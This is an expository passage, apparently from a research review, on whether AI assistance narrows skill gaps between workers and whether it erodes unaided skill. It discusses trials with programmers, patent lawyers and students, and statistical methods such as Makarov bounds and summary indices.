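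The regression tracks the workers who started out stronger and weaker, while a comparison of spreads does not. If a worker on 40 points rose to 90 and another on 80 fell to 50, the spread would still be 40 points, but the two would have changed places. Benzell and Myers warn that studies that look only at the final distribution can miss this.

### From a narrower gap in a task to a gap in pay

The model by Benzell and Myers shows why skill compression may not make pay more equal, even if pay depends only on what each worker produces. People are interested in skill compression largely because they expect it to equalize pay.

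In the simplest version, a job consists of two tasks, such as drafting and judgment, and output is the square root of the worker's skill at one multiplied by her skill at the other. Each task is therefore worth more to someone who is good at the other. Workers let AI do the drafting only if it drafts better than they do. Suppose the weaker worker has a drafting skill of 1 and a judgment of 4, and the stronger has a drafting skill of 4 and a judgment of 9. Their outputs change as AI gets better at drafting:

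| AI's drafting skill | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 1.5 |

At first only the weaker worker benefits, and the difference in output falls by half. Once AI drafts better than both workers, they hand in equally good drafts, but each improvement adds more to the stronger worker's output because that worker has better judgment. By the last row, the difference in output is larger than before AI. If pay followed output, the difference in pay would also be larger, but the stronger worker would earn 1.5 times as much as the weaker one instead of three times as much. Whether the pay gap grows or shrinks therefore also depends on whether it is measured in points or percentages.

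The result also depends on whether the same people are good at both tasks. Suppose the weaker worker is the better drafter, with a drafting skill of 9 and a judgment of 1, for an output of 3. The stronger worker still has 4 and 9, for an output of 6. If AI drafts at a level of 16 for both, their outputs become 4 and 12. The difference grows from 3 to 8 because AI removes the weaker worker's advantage in drafting.

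In a US sample of 1,618 people, Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between scores on the mathematical and verbal parts of the SAT, a college entrance test. The correlation was positive in every industry and occupation they examined. This may explain why most trials have found that AI narrows the gap, if the AI was better than the weakest workers but not yet better than the strongest. But the correlation between skills can be negative inside a firm. If a firm hires only people whose overall output reaches a minimum, and better firms take those far above it, the weak drafters who remain must have good judgment. A trial inside such a firm could find that AI widens the gap even though it would narrow the gap in the whole population.

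Benzell and Myers recommend measuring each worker's skill at each task and how the AI's ability compares. Researchers who did this before a trial might have enough grounds to register a direction. They would still need to be cautious, because the model assumes that workers know when AI is better than they are. It can't explain why the weaker entrepreneurs in Kenya lost, or why consultants did worse on the task that AI got wrong.

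Pay also depends on how many people can do a job, which the experiments hold fixed. Noy and Zhang point out that if programming with AI came to require only basic knowledge, many more people could do it, and wages could fall even as productivity rose. Pay within the occupation might then become more equal because experts no longer earned a premium. Employers may also hire fewer beginners, and those who aren't hired don't appear in comparisons of pay among employees. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that US companies adopting AI cut their hiring of junior employees by 13%, while effects in Denmark were smaller than 1%.

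The experiments gave both groups equal access to AI, but workplaces may not. Cruces and colleagues cite evidence that more educated workers already use it more. Suppose 60% of more educated workers and 30% of less educated workers have access, and that those with access gain as much as similarly educated participants did on average in Cruces and colleagues' experiment. The more educated group's average would rise by 0.50 SD (0.6 × 0.83) and the less educated group's by 0.37 SD (0.3 × 1.24). The gap would grow from 0.55 to about 0.68 SD, even though AI helps less educated users more. The gap would shrink only if less educated workers had access at more than about two thirds of the rate of more educated workers.

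## Does better work with AI come at the cost of skill without it?

Most experiments on the gap between workers measured only what people produced with AI. Some researchers have also tested people's skill without it. Emma Wiles and colleagues, for example, gave non-technical consultants AI for data-science tasks. According to *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), the consultants' new abilities disappeared when they lost access to the AI, which Wiles and colleagues compared to an "exoskeleton".

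Other experiments have found that AI use lowers unaided skill, though some have found an increase. The most promising explanation is that people lose skill when AI does their practice for them and gain skill when it helps them understand. But much of the evidence for this explanation comes from comparing people who chose how to use AI.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin studied whether programmers learn an unfamiliar tool when they use AI to work with it. They paid 52 programmers $150 each to write two short programs with Trio, a library of ready-made code for Python programs that do several things at once. More than half had at least seven years' experience, but none had used Trio. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone could search the web. They had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast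 as possible. Then, without AI, they took a quiz that tested their understanding of Trio's concepts and their ability to read code and find bugs.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (0.74 SD, p = 0.01), which is about 15 percentage points, although the paper reports 17. The 95% interval runs from about 1 to 7 points, so the loss could be small or very large. AI users finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The time limit may have made this difference look smaller, because four people in the control group ran out of time on the second program while everyone with AI finished.

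A pilot with 20 people had suggested a much sharper trade-off. AI users were faster by 1.11 SD (p = 0.03) and scored 1.7 SD lower on the quiz (p = 0.003). Recordings showed people without AI struggling with ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio, such as how to format text, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main study. The time saving in the main study was only about 0.24 SD, judging by its p-value. The two estimates differ by about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could explain the change. If the hints explain it, a small decision about the instructions determined whether AI users appeared to trade learning for speed.

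Small pilots also tend to exaggerate effects, so Shen and Tamkin planned their main study around a quiz effect of 0.85 SD, half of what the pilot had found. The effect in the main study was slightly smaller than that.

The control group may have learned more because it ran into more errors. The median programmer without AI encountered three, compared with one for the median AI user, and some of them forced people to work out how Trio handles its tasks. The gap in quiz scores was largest on the questions about finding bugs. This explanation fits the data, but Shen and Tamkin arrived at it through exploratory analysis.

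### Control participants who used AI in secret

Two earlier pilots failed because people in the control group used AI anyway. In the first, with 39 people, 35% of the control group pasted the instructions into an AI tool and copied back the results. In the second, with 107 people, Shen and Tamkin warned participants about the rule against using AI, and about 25% still broke it. Some used AI for the quiz as well as the programming. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a different recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens and confirm that the control group was working unaided.

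Cheating can bias the result in either direction. Suppose people who practise alone average 67% on a quiz and people who practise with AI average 50%, a true loss of 17 points.

- If 35% of the control group secretly practise with AI, the control average falls to 61%, and the loss appears to be 11 points.
- If a quarter of the control group practise honestly but use AI on the quiz and score 95%, the control average rises to 74%, and the loss appears to be 24 points.
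- If a quarter of both groups use AI on the quiz, the averages become 74% and 61%, and the loss appears to be 13 points.

A team can't correct for this without knowing who cheated and when. Recording screens works for an hour-long study, but it is much harder to check whether lawyers or programmers working at their own desks have avoided every AI tool for three months.

### Six ways of using the same assistant

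Shen and Tamkin also watched the recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people into six patterns, based on what they asked, how often they asked and how much code they wrote themselves.

| Pattern | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation: asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Growing reliance: asked a few questions, then delegated | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
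| Repeated debugging: had the AI find or check errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Conceptual questions: asked about ideas, wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Code with explanations: asked for both together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Code first, understanding later: asked follow-up questions | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three patterns averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three about 69%. The control group averaged about two thirds, so the whole loss came from the half of AI users who relied on the assistant most. Only those who delegated everything clearly saved time, finishing in 19.5 minutes compared with about 23 for the control group.

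The differences between individual patterns mean little because some averages cover so few people. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, so an average over four people has a margin of error of about 20 points. The best pattern's 86% is an average over two people, with a margin of about 29 points. The gap between the two halves is too large to be chance alone, but Shen and Tamkin didn't assign anyone to a pattern. Programmers who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn, or better programmers to begin with.

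### Patent lawyers over three months

The patent-lawyer trial lasted much longer and tested people on their own trade. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports on 133 lawyers recruited from 11 US firms that draft patents for Google. The trial randomly assigned 90 of them to use InFlow, an unreleased Google writing assistant, and 43 to work without it until the trial ended. These group sizes come from the fullest account of them, a Korean summary titled *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026). InFlow could rewrite or insert passages, comment on a draft and look for inconsistencies. Google updated it several times during the trial.

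The lawyers did three test tasks:

1. After about ten days, they drafted part of a patent from an imaginary inventor's notes. Those in the AI group could use InFlow.
2. After about 90 days, they drafted part of a harder one, under the same rules.
3. Also after about 90 days, everyone corrected a badly flawed patent draft without AI.

The third task, which lawyers call redlining, requires judgment as well as care. For example, words like "must" or "essential" can needlessly narrow a patent's protection. Two attorneys from a separate firm graded each piece of work without knowing who had used AI.

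AI raised the quality of drafts by 0.34 SD after ten days and 0.38 SD after 90. Juniors (lawyers with less than seven years' experience) gained more than seniors, as in most studies of skill compression. On the task done without AI, seniors who had previously used it scored 0.45 SD higher than seniors who hadn't. Juniors who had used it scored no higher on average than those who hadn't, but their results varied more, with both higher and lower scores. Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", saying that only lawyers who already had "foundational mental models" improved their underlying skills (Lichtenberg 2026, *The economist behind the 'China shock' tackles Gen Z's AI paradox*).

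The assisted tasks tested drafting and the unaided one tested reviewing, which complicates this explanation. The trial therefore can't show whether anyone became worse at drafting alone. An AI had also written the flawed draft that the lawyers corrected. Three months of checking InFlow's suggestions may have been good practice for that task, especially for seniors who knew what to look for. If so, seniors may have learned to correct AI-written text without becoming better patent lawyers in general.

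Google supplied the tool, ran the study and paid its direct costs, and six of the seven authors work there. Google's involvement is a reason to be cautious about the improvement in drafts, but less so about the finding on juniors, which doesn't help sell the product.

### What 24 juniors can show

Only 91 of the 133 lawyers who started completed the unaided task: 62 of the 90 in the AI group (69%) and 29 of the 43 in the control group (67%). The similar rates are reassuring, but different kinds of people may still have left each group. For instance, AI users might have dropped out because they were learning little, while control participants left because they were busy.

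Attrition probably can't explain all of the seniors' gain. Suppose seniors left at the same rate as everyone else, and the controls who left would have scored the same as those who stayed. The AI users who left would then have had to score about 1.5 SD below those who stayed (0.45/0.31) to cancel the gain. A difference of 0.5 SD would reduce the gain from 0.45 to about 0.3 SD.

The small number of juniors is a bigger problem. Only 24 completed the unaided task, and just seven of those were in the control group. That leaves 67 seniors, 22 of them controls. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of about 1, a simple comparison of averages would be this precise:

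| Group | People with AI / without | Effect on unaided score (SD) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seniors | 45 / 22 | +0.45 | −0.06 to +0.96 |
| Juniors | 17 / 7 | about 0 | −0.9 to +0.9 |
| Difference between the two effects | | about 0.45 | −0.6 to +1.5 |

Adjusting for firm, experience or other characteristics could make the estimates more precise, but the control group would still have only seven people. The interval for juniors easily includes both a gain as large as the seniors' and a loss of the same size. The data barely distinguish the two effects, so they don't show that AI builds seniors' skill but not juniors'. A trial would need about 620 people, split equally between juniors and seniors, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 SD.

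The wider spread among juniors is just as uncertain. With 17 people in one group and seven in the other, a two-sided test would detect a difference in spread only if the standard deviation were about 2.3 times as large with AI as without it. A real increase in spread could mean that AI helped some juniors and harmed others, but it could also have other causes.

The evidence that AI improved assisted drafts is much stronger, because all lawyers contributed to those comparisons (105 on the first draft and 98 on the second) and results were similar on two different tasks.

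### People who gave up sooner

Larger experiments have found losses after only a few minutes with AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with a total of 1,222 adults online. In the first, people solved 12 problems with fractions, such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had an assistant based on GPT-5 that already knew the solutions, so they could get one by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to solve alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

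Participants who had previously had access to AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. However, Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed people who were bad at fractions from the control group, but people in the AI group who were just as bad could pass by asking the AI. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the remaining controls were probably better at fractions from the start.

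The second experiment fixed this with a short test before anyone had AI. Exclusions were then about equal, at 12% and 13%, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%, p = 0.02). The difference in skipping was no longer significant. The gap in correct answers was larger in a third experiment, on reading comprehension. Participants who had used AI answered 76% of the questions correctly and skipped 8%, while controls answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

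Some of these losses may reflect less effort rather than less ability. Even if people would have solved every problem they skipped, the extra skipping would account for at most about half of the shortfall in correct answers in each experiment. They may also have tried less hard on the problems they attempted. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers from AI make unaided work feel slower and more tiring by comparison. They tested people immediately after taking the AI away, so the experiments can't show how long the effect lasts.

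The second experiment also gives good reason to distrust comparisons between ways of using AI. Afterwards, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% hadn't used the AI. They solved 65%, 76% and 89% of the final problems respectively. The people who hadn't used the AI had practised in much the same way as the control group, which solved only 77%. Using AI can't explain that 12-point difference, and it is too large to attribute to chance with any confidence. Those people were probably more able or more motivated, even though the groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start. The same kind of selection could explain part of why people who asked for answers did worst, and part of the gap between Shen and Tamkin's six patterns.

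Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding who gets which kind of AI. In an early and influential experiment, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students in Turkey GPT-4 for maths practice. Students with the ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems but scored 0.19 SD lower on a later exam without the chatbot. Another version gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and Liu and colleagues report that this partly prevented the loss. GPT-4 is now old, but newer models that solve problems more reliably give students even less reason to practise.

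### Experiments in which AI users learned more

Contractor and Reyes found that students with access to an ordinary chatbot did better on a test taken without AI. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Students were randomly assigned to work with or without access to AI, and two supervisors in each room watched for cheating. On the test immediately afterwards, those who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher (0.27 SD, p = 0.03).

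About two thirds of the students with access used the AI. If access made no difference to the others, the effect on those who used it was about 0.27/0.67, or 0.40 SD. The effect of access (0.27 SD) is more useful to a college deciding whether to allow AI, and the effect of use (0.40 SD) is more useful to a student deciding whether to use it.

A week later, students with earlier access still scored 5.1 percentage points higher on a new test. Contractor and Reyes conclude that about 76% of the effect persisted, but their March 2026 version put the figure at about 110%. Most of this difference probably comes from the units, because the March figure compares effects in standard deviations and the July figure of 76% compares them in percentage points. The first test had five questions and the second had ten. Scores on a longer test usually vary less, so a smaller gain in percentage points can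 be just as large in standard deviations.

With AI available, students wrote essays that were hardly better than the control group's. A week later, when everyone wrote unaided, those who had earlier had access to AI wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question. In the first session, they had spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. Students again chose how to use the AI. The test gains lasted among those who had mainly asked it to explain things, while those who had it write for them lost their early advantage in essay quality.

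A trial at the University of Minnesota also found a benefit. About 100 law students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro either from the start of an assignment or only for a final edit, according to Midwest Frontier AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students who used it early did better later, even without it. Both groups used AI, so the trial can't show how early or late use compares with no AI.

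Contractor and Reyes combined their results with 22 other estimates from 13 randomized experiments on learning and found an average gain of 0.18 SD. Losses tended to occur where the AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains were more common where it acted as a coach. For example, classroom practice with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance produced gains of 0.21–0.26 SD. The average depends heavily on which tools researchers chose to test, and many of the successful tools had built-in limits or guidance that an ordinary office assistant lacks.

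### Comparing the studies

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| People and task | Time with AI | Unaided test | Effect on unaided score (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 585 adults, fractions (second experiment) | minutes | immediately | −0.20 |
| 168 adults, reading | minutes | immediately | −0.42 |
| 52 programmers, new library | up to 35 minutes | immediately | −0.74 |
| 211 students, new topic | up to 35 minutes | immediately, and a week later | +0.27 at first, mostly lasting |
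| 67 senior patent lawyers | three months | at the end | +0.45 |
| 24 junior patent lawyers | three months | at the end | about 0, very uncertain |

Time with AI can't by itself explain whether skill rises or falls. The programmers and the students both spent up to 35 minutes with GPT-4o on something new to them, then took a test without it. The programmers lost 0.74 SD and the students gained 0.27 SD, a gap of about three standard errors. The model and the timing of the test were also the same, so they can't explain the difference either.

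The participants' different goals are a likely cause of the different results. The programmers earned a flat fee and were told to finish quickly, and the AI could do the whole job. The students knew they would have to show what they had learned, and each correct answer improved their chance of winning $100, so they had a reason to ask for explanations. Employees with a deadline are probably more like the programmers, and trainees with an exam ahead are probably more like the students. But the two experiments also differed in subject and participants, so comparing them can't prove that incentives caused the different results.

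The evidence on type of use is stronger, because some of it comes from random assignment. In the Turkish experiment, both AI groups had GPT-4, and the version that gave hints did less harm than the one that gave solutions. But in the letter-writing experiments by Lira and colleagues, people learned from a finished example they hadn't helped produce. A good example may be enough when the skill is recognizing and imitating a style, whereas solving an equation or finding a bug requires steps that the finished answer doesn't show.

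Almost nothing is known about how long losses last. Contractor and Reyes tested their students twice and found a lasting gain, but Liu and colleagues tested people only once, within minutes, as did Shen and Tamkin. Some of the losses in those last two studies could disappear after a night's sleep or an hour of ordinary practice.

Prior expertise may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. The senior lawyers gained, and in the student experiment, students with higher grades and test scores tended to gain more. But among the programmers, the AI group did worse at every level of experience. Even the experienced programmers were beginners with Trio, so they may have lacked the knowledge that let senior lawyers judge what the AI had written.

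Experts can also appear to lose skill in their own field. Scientific American reports on doctors who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies and then received an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Before they had the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after they received it, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study was not randomized, and the patients seen without AI may have differed from the earlier ones. If the loss is real, the doctors may have fared differently from the senior lawyers because their AI did the searching for them, while the lawyers' AI produced text that they still had to judge.

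### A trial that could separate the explanations

To separate these explanations, a team would have to randomize how people use AI as well as whether they have it. It could assign new and experienced lawyers at the same firms to one of three conditions for three months: no AI, an assistant that writes drafts, or an assistant that explains and criticizes but doesn't write. Because the lawyers wouldn't choose their own condition, comparing the two assistants would show whether the type of use matters, and comparing new and experienced lawyers within each condition would show whether expertise does.

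Everyone would draft and review documents without AI before the trial, at the end and again a week later, with their screens recorded. Testing both tasks would show whether people get better at reviewing while getting worse at drafting. The test a week later would show whether a loss is more than a brief reaction to losing the tool, as long as nobody used AI during that week. At each test, the team could also pay a random half of the participants for good work. If the loss were much smaller among those paid, low effort would explain much of it. If payment made no difference, a loss of skill would be more likely.

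The team would need about 200 lawyers in each condition, half new and half experienced, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 SD between AI's effects on the two groups. This assumes that baseline scores correlate at 0.7 with final ones. If a third dropped out, as in the patent-lawyer trial, the team would have to recruit about 900 lawyers instead of 133. Few employers could provide so many, so the team would probably have to work with many firms or choose a larger occupation, such as programming or customer support.

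## Can opposite effects be combined into one verdict?

A trial that tests both assisted output and unaided skill may find a gain in one and a loss in the other, and each average may combine people AI helped with people it harmed. An employer still has to decide whether to keep the tool. The data limit how well effects can be added up across people, because an experiment can't show how many individuals a treatment harmed. To add up effects across outcomes, someone has to decide how much each outcome is worth.

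### How many people AI harmed

Suppose that lawyers draft with or without AI for three months and then take a pass-or-fail test alone, and that 70% of each group pass. The average treatment effect is zero, but two very different cases would both produce these pass rates:

| | Pass either way | Pass only without AI (harmed) | Pass only with AI (helped) | Fail either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI affects nobody | 70% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
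| AI harms as many as possible | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0% |

Any lawyer harmed by AI fails the test after using it. Only 30% of the lawyers who use AI fail, so it can't have harmed more than 30%. A bigger trial would measure the two pass rates more precisely, but the share harmed could still be anywhere from 0% to 30%, because no lawyer takes the test both with and without AI.

If p₀ is the pass rate without AI and p₁ the pass rate with it, the share harmed lies between

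max(0, p₀ − p₁) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that pass rates alone can't narrow this range. If AI raised the pass rate from 70% to 80%, it could still have harmed up to 20% of lawyers. If AI lowered the rate from 70% to 60%, it must have harmed at least 10% and could have harmed up to 40%.

Information about people from before the trial can narrow the range. Suppose that a third of the lawyers are novices, whose pass rate is 20% without AI and 50% with it, and that the rest are experienced, with a pass rate of 95% without AI and 80% with it. The overall pass rate is still 70% both with and without AI. But AI harmed between 0% and 20% of the novices and between 15% and 20% of the experienced lawyers, or between 10% and 20% of all the lawyers.

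Kallus applied this method to a French experiment in which unemployed people received job counselling from either a public agency or private firms. Public counselling had a slightly better average effect on finding work within six months, so a policymaker might have switched everyone to it. Based on the averages alone, the switch could have harmed nobody. But when Kallus included people's background characteristics, the lower limit on the share harmed rose above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, which means some people would have found work with private counselling but not with public counselling.

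The method can't identify those people. The lower limit comes entirely from groups in which the average effect is negative, so it makes sense to look for them there. Researchers could get a narrower range by assuming that the treatment never harms anyone, but a study of AI's possible harms is trying to find out whether that is true.

### When the outcome is a score

Researchers can treat a score as a series of pass-or-fail tests by trying every possible pass mark. If more people fall below some mark with AI than without it, at least that many extra people must have lost points. If fewer fall below some mark, at least that many must have gained. The largest differences set the limits:

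max [F₁(y) − F₀(y)] ≤ share harmed ≤ 1 − max [F₀(y) − F₁(y)]

- y is the pass mark, and each maximum is taken over all possible marks.
- F₁(y) is the share of people with AI who score y or less.
- F₀(y) is the same share among people without AI.

Statisticians call these limits Makarov bounds, after the mathematician who first solved the underlying problem. *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference* (Fan and Park, 2006) gives a method for estimating them from a randomized experiment.

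The bounds can be very wide. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and that AI users average 0.4 SD higher. AI could then have harmed anywhere from 0% to 84% of them. To reach 84%, the weakest 16% would have to rise to the top of the scale while everyone else's scores fell. The scores alone can't rule this out, though nobody would expect it. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) notes that no single way of pairing the scores reaches the limit for every size of loss, so researchers shouldn't assume that the worst cases for small and large losses could all occur together.

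Comparing the weakest tenth of AI users with the weakest tenth of the control group shows how the bottom of the distribution changed. It may not show how AI affected individuals, because different kinds of people may be at the bottom in each group. Fan and Park show that such comparisons match the effects on individuals only under strict conditions, one of which is that the treatment leaves everyone in the same rank order.

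### What a wider spread of scores implies

A person's score with AI equals her score without it plus the effect of AI on her. The standard deviation of a sum can't exceed the sum of its terms' standard deviations. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 without AI and 1.3 with it, the individual effects must therefore have a standard deviation of at least 0.3.

The exact figure depends on ρ, the correlation between people's scores with and without AI, which an ordinary trial can't measure:

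σ² = 1.3² + 1.0² − 2ρ × 1.3 × 1.0

Here σ is the standard deviation of the individual effects. It is 0.3 if ρ is 1, about 0.9 if ρ is 0.7, and 2.3 if ρ is −1. In the earlier example of 100 programmers, the spread of task times rose from 2 hours to 2.8, so the effects had a spread of at least 0.8 hours. Their true spread was 2 hours.

A wider spread of scores shows that effects differ, but not that anyone lost. If the effects followed a bell curve with a mean of +0.6 SD and a standard deviation of 0.3, only about 2% of people would lose. If the average effect were zero and scores in both groups followed bell curves, the Makarov bounds would imply that at least 6% lost and at least 6% gained. An unchanged spread wouldn't show that AI affected everyone equally, because a mix of gains and losses can also leave the spread unchanged.

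The estimate of the spread is also imprecise in small samples. With 100 people in each group, the 95% interval for an increase of 0.3 runs from about 0.07 to 0.53. An unreliable tool could also widen the spread of scores by helping on some days and hurting on others, without making any worker consistently better or worse.

### Testing the same people with and without AI

In a crossover design, each person works both with and without AI, in random order. This gives researchers some evidence about how each person's score with AI relates to their score without it, but they need several tasks from each person. Suppose luck on a single task has a standard deviation of 0.7, and the effect of AI varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.3. The difference between one task with AI and one without would then have a standard deviation of about 1.0 from luck alone, which would obscure the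 variation between people. Averaging over ten tasks of each kind would reduce the contribution of luck to about 0.3.

Crossover designs work badly when the first period affects the second. Suppose AI raises scores by 0.4 SD while people use it but then lowers their unaided scores by 0.2 SD. People who start without AI would show the correct gain of 0.4 SD. Those who start with it would show a gain of 0.6 SD, because their unaided scores have fallen. The average would be 0.5 SD, so the harm to their skill would increase the estimated benefit of AI.

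Researchers can check for carry-over by comparing the two orders, but this is less precise because it compares different people. They can also leave a gap between the periods, which helps if the carry-over is only tiredness. A lasting loss of skill is also carry-over, but the trial should measure it rather than remove it. Researchers still need separate groups to measure unaided skill.

### Averaging outcomes into an index

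Researchers often combine related outcomes into a summary index. Kling, Liebman and Katz (2007), in *Experimental Analysis of Neighborhood Effects*, used one to study a US programme that offered housing vouchers by lottery to families in poor neighborhoods. For each outcome, they did the following:

1. They reversed the sign where necessary so that a higher number was better.
2. They subtracted the control group's mean and divided by its standard deviation.
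3. They averaged the results, giving each outcome the same weight.

The index covered 15 measures of health, risky behavior and education for young people aged 15 to 20. Among families offered vouchers that they could use only in low-poverty areas, the overall effect was 0.018 SD (standard error 0.025), but the effect was +0.136 SD for girls and −0.099 SD for boys. Before examining the data, the researchers had decided to analyse girls and boys separately, partly because of earlier research. Some of that research had found larger benefits for boys, so a prediction based on it would have been wrong.

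An index can hide opposite effects on different outcomes in the same way. If AI raises assisted output by 0.4 SD and lowers unaided skill by 0.4 SD, an equally weighted index shows no effect. When the effects go in the same direction, averaging can make the estimate more precise. For example, two independent estimates of +0.2 SD, each with a standard error of 0.1, average to +0.2 SD with a standard error of about 0.07. But Fedchenko (2026), in *Summary Indices in Treatment Effect Estimation*, finds no theoretical support for the common claim that indexes generally improve the power to detect effects.

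A popular alternative, which the economist Michael Anderson proposed in 2008, uses the correlations between outcomes to set the weights. Outcomes that largely repeat others get less weight, and those that add new information get more. These weights can be negative. Suppose that overall quality has a correlation of 0.7 with both accuracy and clarity, which have a correlation of only 0.2 with each other. Anderson's method then gives overall quality a weight of −0.5 and the other two 0.75 each. If AI raised overall quality by 0.4 SD and the others by 0.1 SD, the index would be

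−0.5 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.1 = −0.05.

An index can fall even when every outcome in it improves, if it gives some of those outcomes negative weights. This can happen with real data. In a study of young job seekers, Fedchenko found that the labor-market index gave a weight of −1.04 to having a job and −3.30 to weekly earnings.

Principal component analysis, which gives more weight to outcomes that vary together, can produce negative weights. Lau (2026), in *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes*, re-examined a trial of cash transfers in Ghana in which researchers had used this method to combine six measures of social distancing into one index. The index showed a gain significant at the 1% level, although none of the six measures did. Part of the gain arose because the measure that had fallen most also had the most negative weight, so its fall raised the index. When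 Lau required the weights to be non-negative and made no assumption about which measures were better, the gain was smaller and wasn't significant even at the 10% level.

These methods are common. Lau counted 30 articles in five leading economics journals between 2020 and 2024 that used principal components to combine outcomes, 33 that used equal weights and 23 that used Anderson's method. For AI trials, equal weights are safer than the other two methods, but they still treat 1 SD of output as worth 1 SD of skill.

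### A joint test for movement in any direction

A joint test asks whether AI changed any of the outcomes, so gains and losses can't cancel. The statistician Harold Hotelling introduced the standard version in 1931. When the estimates are independent and the sample is large, researchers divide each by its standard error, square the results and add them. With effects of +0.4 and −0.4 SD and standard errors of 0.15, the total is

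(0.4/0.15)² + (−0.4/0.15)² ≈ 14.2.

If AI affected neither outcome, a total this large would occur in fewer than one trial in 1,000. The formula must account for any correlation between the estimates.

Two gains or two losses would produce the same total, so the joint test can't show whether to keep the tool. Fedchenko considers such tests of limited use for decisions for this reason. A team could register the joint test to check whether anything changed, then test output and skill separately, correcting for multiple tests.

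### How much each outcome is worth

Whether to choose the weights statistically depends on whether the outcomes measure the same thing. Three graders' scores for the same document are noisy measures of one thing, so it makes sense to choose the weights that best reduce the noise. Output and unaided skill are different things, and for such outcomes *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (2021) supports weights based on economic value.

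Kling and colleagues rejected statistical weights for a similar reason in the supplement to their study. Principal component analysis would have given high blood pressure less weight than asthma because it was less closely related to the other health measures, but the researchers didn't consider high blood pressure less important.

A trial of READI, a Chicago programme that offered men at high risk of gun violence an 18-month job and therapy, shows how much the weights can matter. According to the University of Chicago Crime Lab (2023), the programme had no significant effect on an index of three kinds of serious violence. But arrests for one of the three, shootings and homicides, were 65% lower. These crimes cost society the most, and NBER's *Combating Gun Violence with Job Opportunities and Therapy* reports estimated benefits of 3.8 or 18.8 times the programme's cost, depending on which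 benefits the researchers counted. Those estimates are uncertain, and giving shootings more weight after seeing that they had fallen could bias the verdict in the programme's favour. Researchers should therefore fix the weights beforehand. NCEE (2008), the US government's center for evaluating education programmes, likewise advises researchers to specify their main analyses in the study protocol and to test combined outcomes within each area.

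### When lost skill outweighs extra output

An employer can compare output and skill by asking how often people will have to work without AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lawyer's work is worth $200 an hour. AI raises its value by 15%, or $30 an hour. But after a year of using AI, her work is worth 10% less, or $20 an hour less, whenever she works without it. If she works without AI for a share s of her hours, the average gain per hour is

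(1 − s) × $30 − s × $20.

This is zero when s = 30/(30 + 20), or 60%. The firm gains if she works without AI less than 60% of the time and loses if she does so more.

The answer changes if hours worked without AI matter more than hours worked with it. A lawyer, for example, might have to work without AI mainly in court, where a missed point could lose the case.

| Cost of lost skill per unaided hour | Break-even share of time without AI | Hours in a 40-hour week |
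|---|---|---|
| $10 | 75% | 30 |
| $20 | 60% | 24 |
| $120 | 20% | 8 |
| $570 | 5% | 2 |

The trial's uncertainty carries over into this calculation. If the 95% interval for the loss runs from $0 to $40 an hour, the break-even share could be as low as 43%, or the loss might never outweigh the gain. A team can register the formula and the values it will use, then insert the estimates once it has them.

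The calculation also assumes that the loss stays the same, whereas skill may continue to fade. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model this with two equations, which *The Capability Transfer* (2026) sets out as follows:

output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

change in skill per year = κ[S̄(1 − u) − S]

- S is the worker's current skill, and S̄ is the level she could reach by practising without AI.
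- u is how heavily she uses AI, from 0 to 1.
- α is how productive the AI is regardless of her skill.
- β is how much her skill adds to what she produces with AI.
- γ reduces the benefit as she hands over more of her work.
- κ is how quickly her skill adjusts.

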